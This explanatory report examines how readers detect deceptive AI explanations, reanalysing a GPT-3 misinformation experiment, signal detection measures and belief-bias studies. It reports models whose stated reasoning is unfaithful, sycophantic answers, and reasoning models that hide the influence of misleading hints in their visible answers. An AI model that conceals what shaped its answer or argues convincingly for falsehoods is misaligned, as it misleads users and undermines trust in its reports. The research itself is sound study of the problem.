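# Logical validity and other cues people use to reject deceptive AI explanations

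## What is a deceptive AI explanation, and what makes a cue useful?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually support their answers with a few facts, a calculation, or a series of steps that ends in the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call this supporting text an explanation, and warn that a model's responses can sound fluent and convincing even when they are wrong. Readers who don't know the subject well enough to check the facts have to judge the explanation itself. Accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance, and researchers who study it look for features of a response that might help people avoid it.

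A deceptive explanation argues that a false claim is true or that a true claim is false, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, use the same definition and list several possible causes. A model may hallucinate (produce statements with no basis in fact) or reason badly. Training on human ratings may have pushed it towards answers that match what the user already believes, a tendency known as sycophancy. Somebody may also have set out to mislead people or collect clicks. In their hypothetical example, a reader asks a chatbot whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis and is told that two production processes, lyophilization and chromatography, give off carbon monoxide. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but no evidence links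 either to significant greenhouse emissions, and few readers would know that.

The definition requires little intent to deceive, as the prompts in *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) show. One prompt gives a model a question with a wrong answer, states that the answer has already been proven correct, and asks the model to explain why it is correct. Another states that a right answer has been proven wrong and asks the model to explain why it is wrong. If there is any deception at this stage, the prompt writer has deceived the model. The model's output is still a deceptive explanation because it gives readers a case for a falsehood.

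Even a badly muddled argument for a true claim is not a deceptive explanation under this definition. A reader who rejects the claim because the argument is bad has made a mistake, which is counted as an error in the rest of this report.

### Justification and faithful report

An explanation of this kind is a justification. As Kim and colleagues point out, it gives reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be the reasons why the model produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, solved "36 + 59" partly with internal features that worked like a lookup table (add something near 36 to something near 60) and partly with features that calculated. When researchers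 asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying. The column method does give 95, so this is a valid justification, but it is not how the model computed the answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) use another meaning of "deceptive", based on faithfulness. They compare the explanation with the model's own behaviour, so an explanation that hides the role of gender in a hiring decision, for instance, is deceptive even if the model really made that decision. The column-by-column account of 36 + 59 is deceptive by this definition, but not by one based on whether the verdict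 is true, because the sum is right.

Sometimes an explanation supports a wrong answer and also omits what led the model to it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave exam questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working at length before the visible answer. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or confidential information. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of those cases, the working contained words that referred to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither the working nor the visible answer contained such words. So in about two thirds of these cases, the visible answer gave readers no sign that the hint had influenced it. These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords, and some of them ("pattern", "source") can appear for unrelated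 reasons.

An explanation can show signs of an influence it doesn't mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) collects cases in which a hint changed the model's reasoning without appearing in it. Some of the altered reasoning contains new factual errors, and some stretches the meaning of a word. In one case, an "electrical path" becomes a physical path that nothing may obstruct. A reader could catch that step without access to the model.

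An unfaithful explanation can also be a good argument. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the answer is fixed before the model writes any reasoning. Barristers also start from a fixed conclusion, and their arguments can still be judged on their merits. A reader can't determine from the text alone how the model arrived at its answer, but can check whether the stated reasons support that answer.

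### Validity, soundness and truth

In logic, "support" has a strict meaning. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements it starts from, are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Barez and colleagues use "sound" more loosely, for reasoning that follows the proper standards of its field. Three versions of a short argument about spiders show the difference between validity and soundness. Spiders are not insects, so any explanation that concludes they are is deceptive.

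| Version | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with a false premise | All animals with an outer skeleton are insects. A spider has an outer skeleton. So a spider is an insect. | False |
| Invalid, with true premises | All insects have an outer skeleton. A spider has an outer skeleton. So a spider is an insect. | False |
| Sound | Adult insects have six legs. An adult spider has eight. So a spider is not an insect. | True |

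Anyone who accepts the premises of the valid version must also accept its conclusion, but the first premise is false because crabs have outer skeletons too. In the invalid version, both premises are true, but they don't rule out animals that have outer skeletons and aren't insects, such as spiders.

A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise, because if all the premises were true, the conclusion would be true as well. If a deceptive explanation is valid, close reading will therefore find no flaw in its logic, and the reader needs knowledge from outside the argument to find the factual error. Schneider and colleagues prove a related result about automated classifiers: a system that always labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, with matching explanations, cannot be detected by anyone who does not know what a cat is.

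An invalid argument does not show that its conclusion is false. If "beetle" replaces "spider" in the invalid version, the reasoning is just as poor, but the conclusion is now true. Someone who notices the flaw has lost one reason to believe the claim and should return to what they thought before reading it.

Validity is also a demanding standard for ordinary prose. "Five large trials found that the drug lowers blood pressure, so it lowers blood pressure" is invalid, since all five trials could have been wrong, but it is still a good reason to believe the conclusion. Writers also leave out premises they take for granted, and many invalid explanations become valid once a charitable reader fills in those premises. Any experiment that sorts explanations by validity therefore depends on how much the researchers chose to fill in, including the one by Danry and colleagues, who call an explanation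 valid when its truth necessarily implies the truth of the verdict.

### What a cue has to do

If a logical gap does not disprove a claim, it may still be a warning sign. A cue is a feature of an explanation that a reader can observe and use as evidence about whether the conclusion is true. Four of them matter here, and the spider can serve for all four:

- **Reasoning that does not support the conclusion.** The reader sees statements that could all be true while the verdict is false, as in the argument from outer skeletons.
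- **Internal inconsistency.** The reader sees statements that cannot all be true, such as six legs for the spider in one line and eight in another.
- **Hedging.** The reader sees wording that signals uncertainty: "I'm not sure, but a spider is probably an insect."
- **Conflict with what the reader already knows.** The reader sees the statement that spiders have six legs, and remembers counting eight.

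Unlike the other three cues, conflict with prior knowledge depends on the reader. It is also the only one that can expose a false premise in an argument that is valid, consistent and confident.

A cue helps only if it appears more often in false explanations than in true ones. Suppose that 40 of every 100 false explanations contain a contradiction, and 10 of every 100 true ones do. If half of all explanations are false, then 4 in 5 explanations with a contradiction are false, and the cue is a good one. If only one explanation in ten is false, the figure falls to 4 in 13, and most explanations with a contradiction argue for something true.

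Some true explanations contain contradictions. Barez and colleagues describe a pattern in which a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, but a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the correct perimeter. A reader who took the contradiction as proof of error would reject a correct answer.

People often rely on cues that fail this test. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, note that people do no better than chance at detecting lies, because most of the cues they use are unreliable. Cues to false news are more reliable. False stories tend to be more sensational, surprising and slanted than true ones, and the outlets people trust least publish more of them. Pooling data from 67 articles with 194,438 participants, Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false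 news, a difference of 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). But those participants rated news items, mostly headlines alone. A language model can write a false explanation in the same even tone as a true one, so we can't assume the result applies to AI explanations.

Readers also have to notice the cue. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, write that participants often do not engage deeply with explanations and may instead rely on fluency or superficial signs of expertise. They also write that some signs of unreliability are hard to notice without knowledge of the subject. In the example above, a reader who notices only half of the contradictions, and rejects every explanation where they notice one, will catch 20 false explanations in 100 rather than 40. Training in that one cue could not raise the number above 40, because a reader who noticed every contradiction would catch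 only that many.

Readers who notice a cue also have to act on it. They may see that a step does not follow and still accept the answer, because the conclusion sounds right or because they trust the AI over their own judgment.

### Discrimination and blanket scepticism

Suppose reader A rejects 70% of false explanations and 60% of true ones, while reader B rejects 50% of false explanations and 20% of true ones. A catches more false explanations, but B is better at telling them apart from true ones.

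A rejection rate reflects both how well a reader tells false explanations from true ones and how readily they reject explanations in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, measures the two separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the model behind it in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Applied to explanations, the model assumes that each one arouses some suspicion in the reader, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold, the response criterion. False explanations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. Discrimination is the degree to which a reader rejects false explanations more often than true ones. The theory measures it as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between the average suspicion for false explanations and the average for true ones. The position of the threshold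 does not affect d′.

Call the share of false explanations that a reader rejects H, for hits, and the share of true explanations that the same reader rejects F, for false alarms. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, larger ones become positive and smaller ones negative. For the two readers:

- A: z(0.70) − z(0.60) = 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27
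- B: z(0.50) − z(0.20) = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84

A reader who cannot tell true from false has a d′ of 0, and A is not far above that. The measure of the threshold, c, is minus the average of z(H) and z(F). It is −0.39 for A, who leans towards rejecting, and +0.42 for B, who leans towards accepting. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) applies both formulas to COVID-19 headlines but counts accepting a true headline as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

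If half of all explanations are false, A judges 55 in 100 correctly and B judges 65. A is more accurate only where more than two thirds of explanations are false and rejecting nearly everything works well. Even there, B could do better than A by becoming more suspicious. With a threshold low enough to reject 60% of true explanations, as A does, B would reject about 86% of false ones, compared with A's 70%. These calculations assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for true and false explanations. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful, and researchers cannot test it from accept-or-reject answers alone.

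Suppose a warning about AI errors moves B from rejecting 50% of false and 20% of true explanations to rejecting 80% and 50%. B catches far more false explanations, but d′ is still 0.84. This is blanket scepticism, in which a reader rejects more explanations of every kind but is no better at telling true from false. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a courtroom parallel, in which instructions on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they could tell guilty from innocent defendants.

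Something similar happens with news. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of stories that went against their politics (Cohen's *d* = 0.78), with no significant change in how well they told true from false. Participants already erred slightly towards doubt overall, so news readers may not need more suspicion. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also cites recent studies in which lessons in resisting misinformation made people more inclined to call any statement false.

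An experiment that shows people only false explanations cannot detect any of this. It would record 70% for A and 50% for B, and so rank the two readers in the wrong order.

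## Do people reject a false explanation when its reasoning does not support its conclusion?

Danry and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. They showed participants a mix of honest and deceptive explanations, avoiding the mistake of showing only false ones, and participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. The researchers concluded that readers are more likely to reject the case for a false headline when its logic is invalid. Their published figures support a weaker conclusion. Readers believed false headlines slightly less when the AI backed them with invalid reasoning, but there was no clear difference for true headlines or trivia, and the difference for false headlines may have come from the headlines themselves rather than the logic.

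### How the experiment worked

The 2025 paper focuses on 589 people who rated news headlines. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on the same experiment, gives more detail on another 610 people who rated trivia, and lists the statements with their explanations. All participants were US citizens from Prolific, an online panel.

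Each participant saw 20 statements in random order and rated each from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then gave its verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. The slider started at the first answer, so anyone who did nothing kept it. Each participant was randomly assigned to see either a label alone ("This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE") or a label followed by an explanation for all 20 statements. Among the headline readers, 289 saw only labels and 300 also saw explanations. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong in both formats.

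The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-3, which they describe as the most advanced language model available at the time. They gave it 12 sample explanations from a collection based on PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, and had it complete each of the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." five times for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked the results by how close their meaning was to the headline and how few words they repeated. The researchers kept the highest-ranked explanations and checked their facts and logic by hand. They then discarded some at random until valid and invalid explanations were about equally common. This left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

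Each author judged validity by breaking the headline and explanation down into premises, inferences and a conclusion. They settled disagreements by discussion but don't report how often they disagreed.

One of the false headlines claimed that Planned Parenthood, an organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. GPT-3's deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". The researchers coded this explanation as invalid, because the organisation could have announced a bus tour without announcing an Abort-a-Palooza. They coded the honest explanation, that the organisation had said nothing about such an event, as valid.

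### What deceptive explanations did to belief

The table gives the average rating after the AI's feedback, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's main regression.

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

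In Danry and colleagues' study, a wrong label had an effect of +0.71 on false headlines (from 1.68 to 2.39) and −1.01 on true ones (from 3.62 to 2.61). The coefficient they report for true headlines, −1.72, is easy to misread because it is an interaction term, which measures how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. Adding it to 0.71 gives the actual effect, −1.01.

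The reported effects of adding an explanation, a further +0.32 on false headlines and a further −0.72 on true ones, are also interaction terms. With all the terms added up, a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points more than a wrong label did, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.25 points more. Most of the harm therefore came from the label. But readers still rated true headlines 0.22 points above false ones after a wrong label, whereas they rated them 0.28 points below after a deceptive explanation.

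On average, readers went along with the AI's verdict on true headlines but leaned against its verdict on false ones, where the average rating of 2.64 is still on the "false" side of the midpoint.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, a comparison they had not preregistered. They measured persuasion as the size of the change in a participant's rating. On false headlines, ratings changed by 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, they changed by 0.54 and 0.94. (The paper's table labels the true-headline column "Trivia Items", but the two columns' observations add up to the 6,000 ratings from headline readers who saw explanations.) Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like false news, may benefit from novelty and emotional content.

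A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to move people because people, on average, already leaned the right way. If every revision went in the direction of the AI's verdict, readers started at about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. From 2.0, an honest explanation can lower a rating by at most 1 point, but a deceptive one can raise it by 3. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest* (2022), an earlier experiment with GPT-3 explanations of headlines, found deceptive explanations only as convincing as honest ones.

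With trivia, deceptive explanations added almost nothing to the effect of a wrong label. The label alone raised the average rating of false trivia from 2.29 to 3.48, past the midpoint, and with an explanation the rating was 3.47. For true trivia, the label alone lowered the rating from 3.81 to 2.43. With an explanation it was 2.25, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so don't need reasons to change their minds. They also found that participants claimed less knowledge of false trivia than of false headlines, which may explain why the label alone changed their ratings so much.

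### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Danry and colleagues looked for personal traits that might protect people from deceptive AI feedback. One was cognitive reflection, which they tested with three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Earlier research had found that people who do well on such puzzles are better at recognising false news. But Danry and colleagues found no significant interaction between puzzle scores and deceptive feedback, with or without explanations. In their regression, readers who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles rated false headlines only 0.05 points lower after a deceptive explanation. Three puzzles are a coarse measure, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

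Trust in the AI system made more difference. Among readers who saw a wrong label on a false headline, those with trust one standard deviation higher gave ratings about 0.32 points higher. With a deceptive explanation, the difference was 0.35 points, so trusting readers were easier to mislead in both formats, and by a similar amount. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported more trust because the AI had already persuaded them.

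The result for knowledge needs more care. Participants rated how much they knew about the topic of each headline, and the authors report that self-rated knowledge went with greater belief in false headlines after a deceptive explanation (+0.18, p = 0.02). They suggest overconfidence as a possible reason. However, +0.18 is another interaction term. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the change in belief in a false headline for each extra standard deviation of self-rated knowledge:

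- after a correct label, −0.11
- after a wrong label, −0.16
- after an honest explanation, −0.18
- after a deceptive explanation, −0.05

People who claimed more knowledge were slightly less likely to believe a false headline, but a deceptive explanation removed most of that advantage. They were not more likely to believe one in any of the four conditions. With true headlines, much of the advantage remained after a deceptive explanation. For each extra standard deviation of claimed knowledge, belief was 0.30 points higher after a wrong label and 0.21 points higher after a deceptive explanation.

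### Valid and invalid explanations compared

The main evidence on validity comes from a separate regression. Four of its coefficients give the predicted rating of a false headline, which is 1.66 when the explanation is honest and valid. A deceptive explanation raises the prediction by 0.92, and an invalid one raises it by 0.12. If the explanation is both deceptive and invalid, both increases apply, but an interaction term subtracts 0.35.

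- Deceptive and valid: 1.66 + 0.92 = 2.58
- Deceptive and invalid: 1.66 + 0.92 + 0.12 − 0.35 = 2.35

Danry and colleagues report −0.35 (p = 0.02) as the amount by which invalid reasoning lowered belief, but the predicted difference between deceptive explanations with valid and invalid reasoning is 0.23. The other 0.12 comes from honest explanations. Readers were slightly less convinced when the AI correctly called a headline false but gave an invalid reason. The paper gives no p-value for the 0.23.

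The same arithmetic gives predictions for true headlines and trivia. For a true claim, a deceptive explanation argues that the claim is false, so readers who resist it give a higher rating. The last column adjusts for this, so a positive number means invalid reasoning was less persuasive.

| Claim | Valid deceptive explanation | Invalid deceptive explanation | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 2.58 | 2.35 | 0.23 |
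| True headline | 2.48 | 2.46 | −0.02 |
| False trivia | 3.48 | 3.44 | 0.04 |
| True trivia | 2.34 | 2.49 | 0.15 |

Invalid reasoning made almost no difference with true headlines or false trivia. The 0.15 difference for true trivia is in the expected direction, but it is the sum of four coefficients with standard errors between 0.15 and 0.31, none of them statistically significant.

In the authors' regression, deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines even when the explanations were invalid. Among invalid explanations, the predicted rating is 1.78 when the explanation is honest and 2.35 when it is deceptive, a difference of 0.57 points. The difference for valid explanations is 0.92 points, so by this measure deceptive explanations kept about three fifths of their effect when the reasoning was invalid. This contradicts the authors' statement in their discussion that they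 found no effect when the explanations were invalid.

The intended claim may be that an invalid explanation adds nothing to the effect of a wrong label. That could be true, since the label alone produced an average rating of 2.39, close to the 2.35 for invalid explanations. But the 2.35 seems to include ratings from people who saw no explanation, so the comparison can't show whether the claim is true.

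Validity mattered for false headlines but not for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that this is because it is harder to convince people that something false is true, so the argument has to be better. Another possible reason is the way GPT-3 argued that true headlines were false. It often just denied them. When one headline reported that the Florida House had passed a bill to create an election police force, the deceptive explanation was that it had not passed such a bill. An argument that uses its conclusion as a premise is valid, because the conclusion has to be true if the premise is, but it gives readers no additional reason to believe the conclusion. Many of the invalid explanations for true headlines questioned the source instead. In one, GPT-3 dismissed an opinion poll because a conservative group had paid for it. That doesn't prove the poll is wrong, but a sensible reader might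 well see it as a reason for doubt.

For a second analysis, reported in the preprint, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 split each deceptive explanation into separate claims and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that each claim supported the verdict. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 1.26 points more belief in false headlines and 0.73 points more belief in false trivia. GPT-4's estimates of how true the claims would seem had no significant effect on belief in headlines. The preprint also reports an effect of −1.36 for true headlines, but this is again an interaction term, so the total effect for them is 1.26 − 1.36 = −0.10, or almost nothing.

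This fits the idea that readers respond to how well an explanation seems to support a false headline. But the scores are GPT-4's guesses about what the public would accept as support, which can differ greatly from what follows logically. Nobody asked the participants whether the reasoning made sense to them.

### Doubts about the result

The regression seems to use the wrong data. Danry and colleagues write that they restricted the validity analysis to people who saw explanations. That would leave 6,000 ratings (300 people, 20 headlines each), but the table lists 11,780, the number for all 589 headline readers. The averages also suggest that the analysis used the full sample. People who saw deceptive explanations of false headlines gave an average rating of 2.64. Both averages in the analysis, 2.58 and 2.35, are lower than that, so no mixture of them can produce it.

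If so, nearly half of the ratings came from people who saw only a label and had no reasoning to react to. Including their ratings would lower the measured effect of validity, so the effect might be larger than 0.23 among people who read the explanations.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers coded validity, and their descriptions conflict. According to the note under the table, they coded valid as 0 and invalid as 1, which the calculations above assume. According to the methods section, they standardised the variable. One unit would then cover only about half the distance between valid and invalid, and the gap for false headlines would be about 0.46 instead of 0.23. The paper's averages fit standardised coding better. Across all 589 readers, deceptive feedback on false headlines produced an average of 2.52. The validity regression implies the same figure with standardised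 coding, but 2.43 with 0 and 1. The objection to the "no effect" claim holds either way, because the effect of invalid deceptive feedback is 0.57 under both codings.

The extra term for true headlines is −0.31 in the paper's text but +0.31 in its table. The positive value must be right, because the negative one would put the predicted rating for invalid explanations of true headlines at 1.84, which is too low to fit the paper's other averages.

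#### The headlines differed as well as the logic

A more serious problem is that the study did not randomly assign headlines to valid or invalid explanations. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, either valid or invalid, so nobody rated the same headline with both. For false headlines, the study compares only four with valid deceptive explanations to seven with invalid ones.

The valid group has claims that Michelle Obama thinks she and her husband deserve seats on the Supreme Court, that Elon Musk offered to buy Facebook and then delete it, that Vladimir Putin was accused of beheading bioweapon engineers, and that Putin bombed a villa Joe Biden owns in Ukraine. The invalid group includes claims that former vice-president Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantánamo Bay, that Michelle Obama filed for divorce because her husband announced he is gay, that Anthony Fauci received a Nobel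 Peace Prize, and that the Biden administration begged Donald Trump for nuclear command codes. Many readers would probably find Musk's offer easier to believe than Cheney's execution, whatever explanations came with them.

If the four headlines in the valid group were simply more believable, that could account for the whole gap between valid and invalid deceptive explanations, even if readers noticed no logic at all. A difference in believability would explain little of the other 0.12, the difference between valid and invalid honest explanations, because a similar share of headlines in each group had an invalid honest explanation (two of the four in the valid group and three of the other seven). But that 0.12 has a standard error of 0.09 and is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

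Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues could have reduced this problem by analysing how far each rating moved, since they had recorded what people thought before the feedback. Their validity regression predicts the final rating instead. Another check would be to measure the gap between the two groups of headlines among people who saw only labels. If it is just as large there, it can't be due to the explanations. Anyone could run both checks, because the researchers have posted the ratings and their analysis code in a public repository, *deceptive-ai*.

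With only 11 false headlines, one or two unusual ones could change the result. The standard errors account for repeated ratings of the same headline, but such corrections are less reliable with so few headlines. For headlines, the paper also reports 16 coefficients for reflection, trust, knowledge and validity. It mentions no correction for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence.

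#### What the authors counted as valid

None of the four "valid" deceptive explanations of false headlines is valid in the strict sense:

- **Musk and Facebook.** GPT-3 wrote that Musk had offered to buy the company, but nothing about deleting it.
- **The villa.** Four bombs hit a highway that runs past the village where Biden supposedly has a villa. The villa could still be standing.
- **The Supreme Court.** Michelle Obama "made that exact prediction" at a fundraiser. People can predict an appointment without thinking they deserve it.
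- **The beheadings.** The government in Kyiv accused pro-Russian forces, which is not the same as accusing Putin.

Some of the invalid explanations have gaps of about the same size. One headline claimed the military had said Biden had no nuclear launch codes, and the explanation was that he had no access to the procedures for ordering a nuclear strike. Other explanations have little or nothing to do with their headlines. For the Obama divorce, GPT-3 gave a quotation in which someone argues that Hillary Clinton's presidency would be a third term for Obama. For the claim about Trump and the nuclear codes, it wrote that Trump's campaign had complained that Biden was hiding from his record.

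The coding seems to track relevance more closely than validity. The MIT Media Lab project page *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title". The paper also defines an invalid explanation as one whose truth is independent of the truth of the verdict. By that definition, an argument with one missing step wouldn't count as invalid, since its premises would still make the conclusion more likely. A reader can recognise an off-topic explanation without being able to find a gap in a relevant one. So if readers did react to the explanations, they may have noticed only the most obvious failures, and the result doesn't show how they would treat a relevant argument with one bad step.

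The explanation for the Cheney headline also contradicts itself. It describes a photograph of a dead man in his underwear, then describes him as wearing an orange shirt and black pants. People who rejected the explanation may have noticed this contradiction rather than the lack of support for its conclusion.

In a figure in the preprint, Danry and colleagues mark the trivia statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and label the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive. In the full list of items, they mark the statement as false and label the explanations correctly, so the mistake may be confined to the figure.

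Another item in the list looks wrong. The list marks "Bugatti cars are made in Italy" as false but counts the verdict "FALSE" as deceptive and "TRUE" as honest, although the "honest" explanation describes Bugatti as a French manufacturer. If participants saw the item in this form, its feedback was coded backwards. One item among 28 would have little effect on the averages, but it makes the absence of a validity effect for trivia a little harder to interpret.

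### Whether the cue could have helped

Noticing invalid reasoning could not have helped readers tell deceptive explanations from honest ones in this experiment. By design, 14 of the 28 deceptive explanations of headlines were invalid, and so were 14 of the 28 honest ones. A reader who rejected all of the invalid explanations and only the invalid explanations would have rejected half of each group, for a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing.

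Balancing made sense as a way to separate the effect of validity from the effect of deception, but it means the experiment can show only whether readers respond to invalid reasoning, not whether they are right to. Whether they are right depends on how often models give invalid reasons for false claims compared with true ones. The paper mentions that validity was unevenly distributed before the surplus explanations were discarded, but it doesn't give the numbers.

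This weakens the paper's practical conclusion that teaching people logic could protect them from deceptive explanations. A reader who had learned to reject every invalid argument would have rejected half of the honest explanations in this set. For example, the AI correctly said that a headline about Biden visiting American troops in Poland was true, but its only reason was that Biden had been in Poland in March.

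Nobody appears to have replicated the validity result, reanalyzed the ratings, or directly manipulated the validity of AI explanations by giving some readers a valid explanation for a claim and others an invalid one. A simple version of that experiment could use the Musk headline. Half of the readers could see an explanation in which he offers to buy Facebook and promises to delete it. The other half could see one of the same length in which he makes the offer but promises to keep Facebook running under a new name. The headline would be equally believable to both groups, so any difference in belief would have to come from the explanation. Asking both groups whether the explanation supported the headline would separate readers who missed the gap from those who saw it and believed the headline anyway.

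## How do prior beliefs and author labels affect the rejection of bad reasoning?

Danry and colleagues could not separate the logic of an explanation from the believability of its headline. Decades earlier, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) had varied validity and believability independently, using short arguments, in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Their participants reliably rejected invalid reasoning only when they already doubted its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by whether it follows from the premises.

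### Logic against belief

A syllogism is an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. Evans and colleagues embedded each syllogism in a passage of about 80 words, written like a current affairs article. A passage about working dogs contained these two premises among other remarks:

- No highly trained dogs are vicious.
- Some police dogs are vicious.

Suppose that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. It follows that some police dogs are not highly trained, but not that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. Every highly trained dog could be a police dog, and both premises would still be true. But people find the second conclusion obvious and the first doubtful, so here belief conflicts with logic. If "police dogs" and "highly trained dogs" are swapped in the premises, the conclusion that people already believe does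 follow.

In the first experiment, 24 students each judged four passages, one for each combination of validity and believability. They had to assume everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Two more experiments, with 64 and 32 students, ruled out other causes, such as a preference for conclusions that mention the categories in a certain order. The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument.

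| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Validity made a larger difference when the conclusion was unbelievable (38 to 49 percentage points) than when it was believable (none in the first experiment and 20 to 24 points in the other two). This interaction between validity and believability was statistically significant in the first two experiments and just short of significance in the third (p = 0.067), where the instructions put more stress on logical necessity.

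The bias did not depend on the prose around the premises. In the second experiment, students who saw only the premises did about as badly as the others. The students also weren't all either consistently logical or consistently illogical. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that first argument, 8 accepted the other.

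The students had to ignore what they knew about dogs, but readers of AI explanations want to know whether a claim is true, and they can legitimately use prior knowledge to judge that. A reader who accepts the bad argument about police dogs still ends up with a true belief. The bias does harm when a false claim sounds plausible, because the reader then counts a worthless argument as support for it. It also does harm when a true claim sounds wrong, because the reader may reject a valid argument for it, as the students did with between 38% and 54% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they doubted.

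Belief bias might also explain why Danry and colleagues found a validity effect for false headlines but not for true ones. On average, deceptive verdicts seem to have contradicted a fairly clear opinion about false headlines but only a slight leaning about true ones. If people notice bad logic mainly when they doubt the conclusion, the validity effect should appear for false headlines. But differences between the headlines themselves could also explain the pattern.

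### Does doubt make people reason better?

Evans and colleagues considered three explanations for the interaction. One is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and examine the reasoning only if the conclusion seems wrong, which is now called selective scrutiny. Another is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The invalid conclusions in these experiments were all compatible with the premises, and someone who sees that the premises neither prove nor rule out a conclusion may feel entitled to rely on belief.

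The last explanation concerned the materials. A separate group had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about one point below the middle. Prior beliefs may therefore have increased acceptance of believable conclusions more than rejection of unbelievable ones.

To test selective scrutiny, Evans and colleagues recorded 48 students thinking aloud. If doubt leads people to check the reasoning, students who mentioned the conclusion first should have gone on to mention the premises more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so in 31% of cases, compared with 27% when it was believable, a difference far too small to explain the results. Even students who mentioned the premises first showed the bias. They accepted 54% of the believable but invalid conclusions and rejected 30% of the unbelievable but valid ones. The researchers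 therefore favoured one of the other two explanations. They also thought that some students were justifying an answer they had already reached, so the recordings are an imperfect guide to how the students reasoned.

Later theories kept the idea that doubt changes how people reason. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reviews one theory in which people first picture a situation that fits the premises. For the passage about dogs, they might picture some vicious police dogs and some well-trained dogs that belong to farmers. The believable conclusion holds in that picture, so they accept it. They look for another picture that fits the premises, in which the conclusion might fail, only when the conclusion is unbelievable. With a believable conclusion, they would therefore never think of the case where all the well-trained dogs work for the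 police.

#### The response-bias argument

Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged all of these theories in 2010. They argued that doubt only makes people less willing to call an argument valid, without improving their reasoning. In signal detection terms, believability would move the threshold but leave d′, the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, unchanged.

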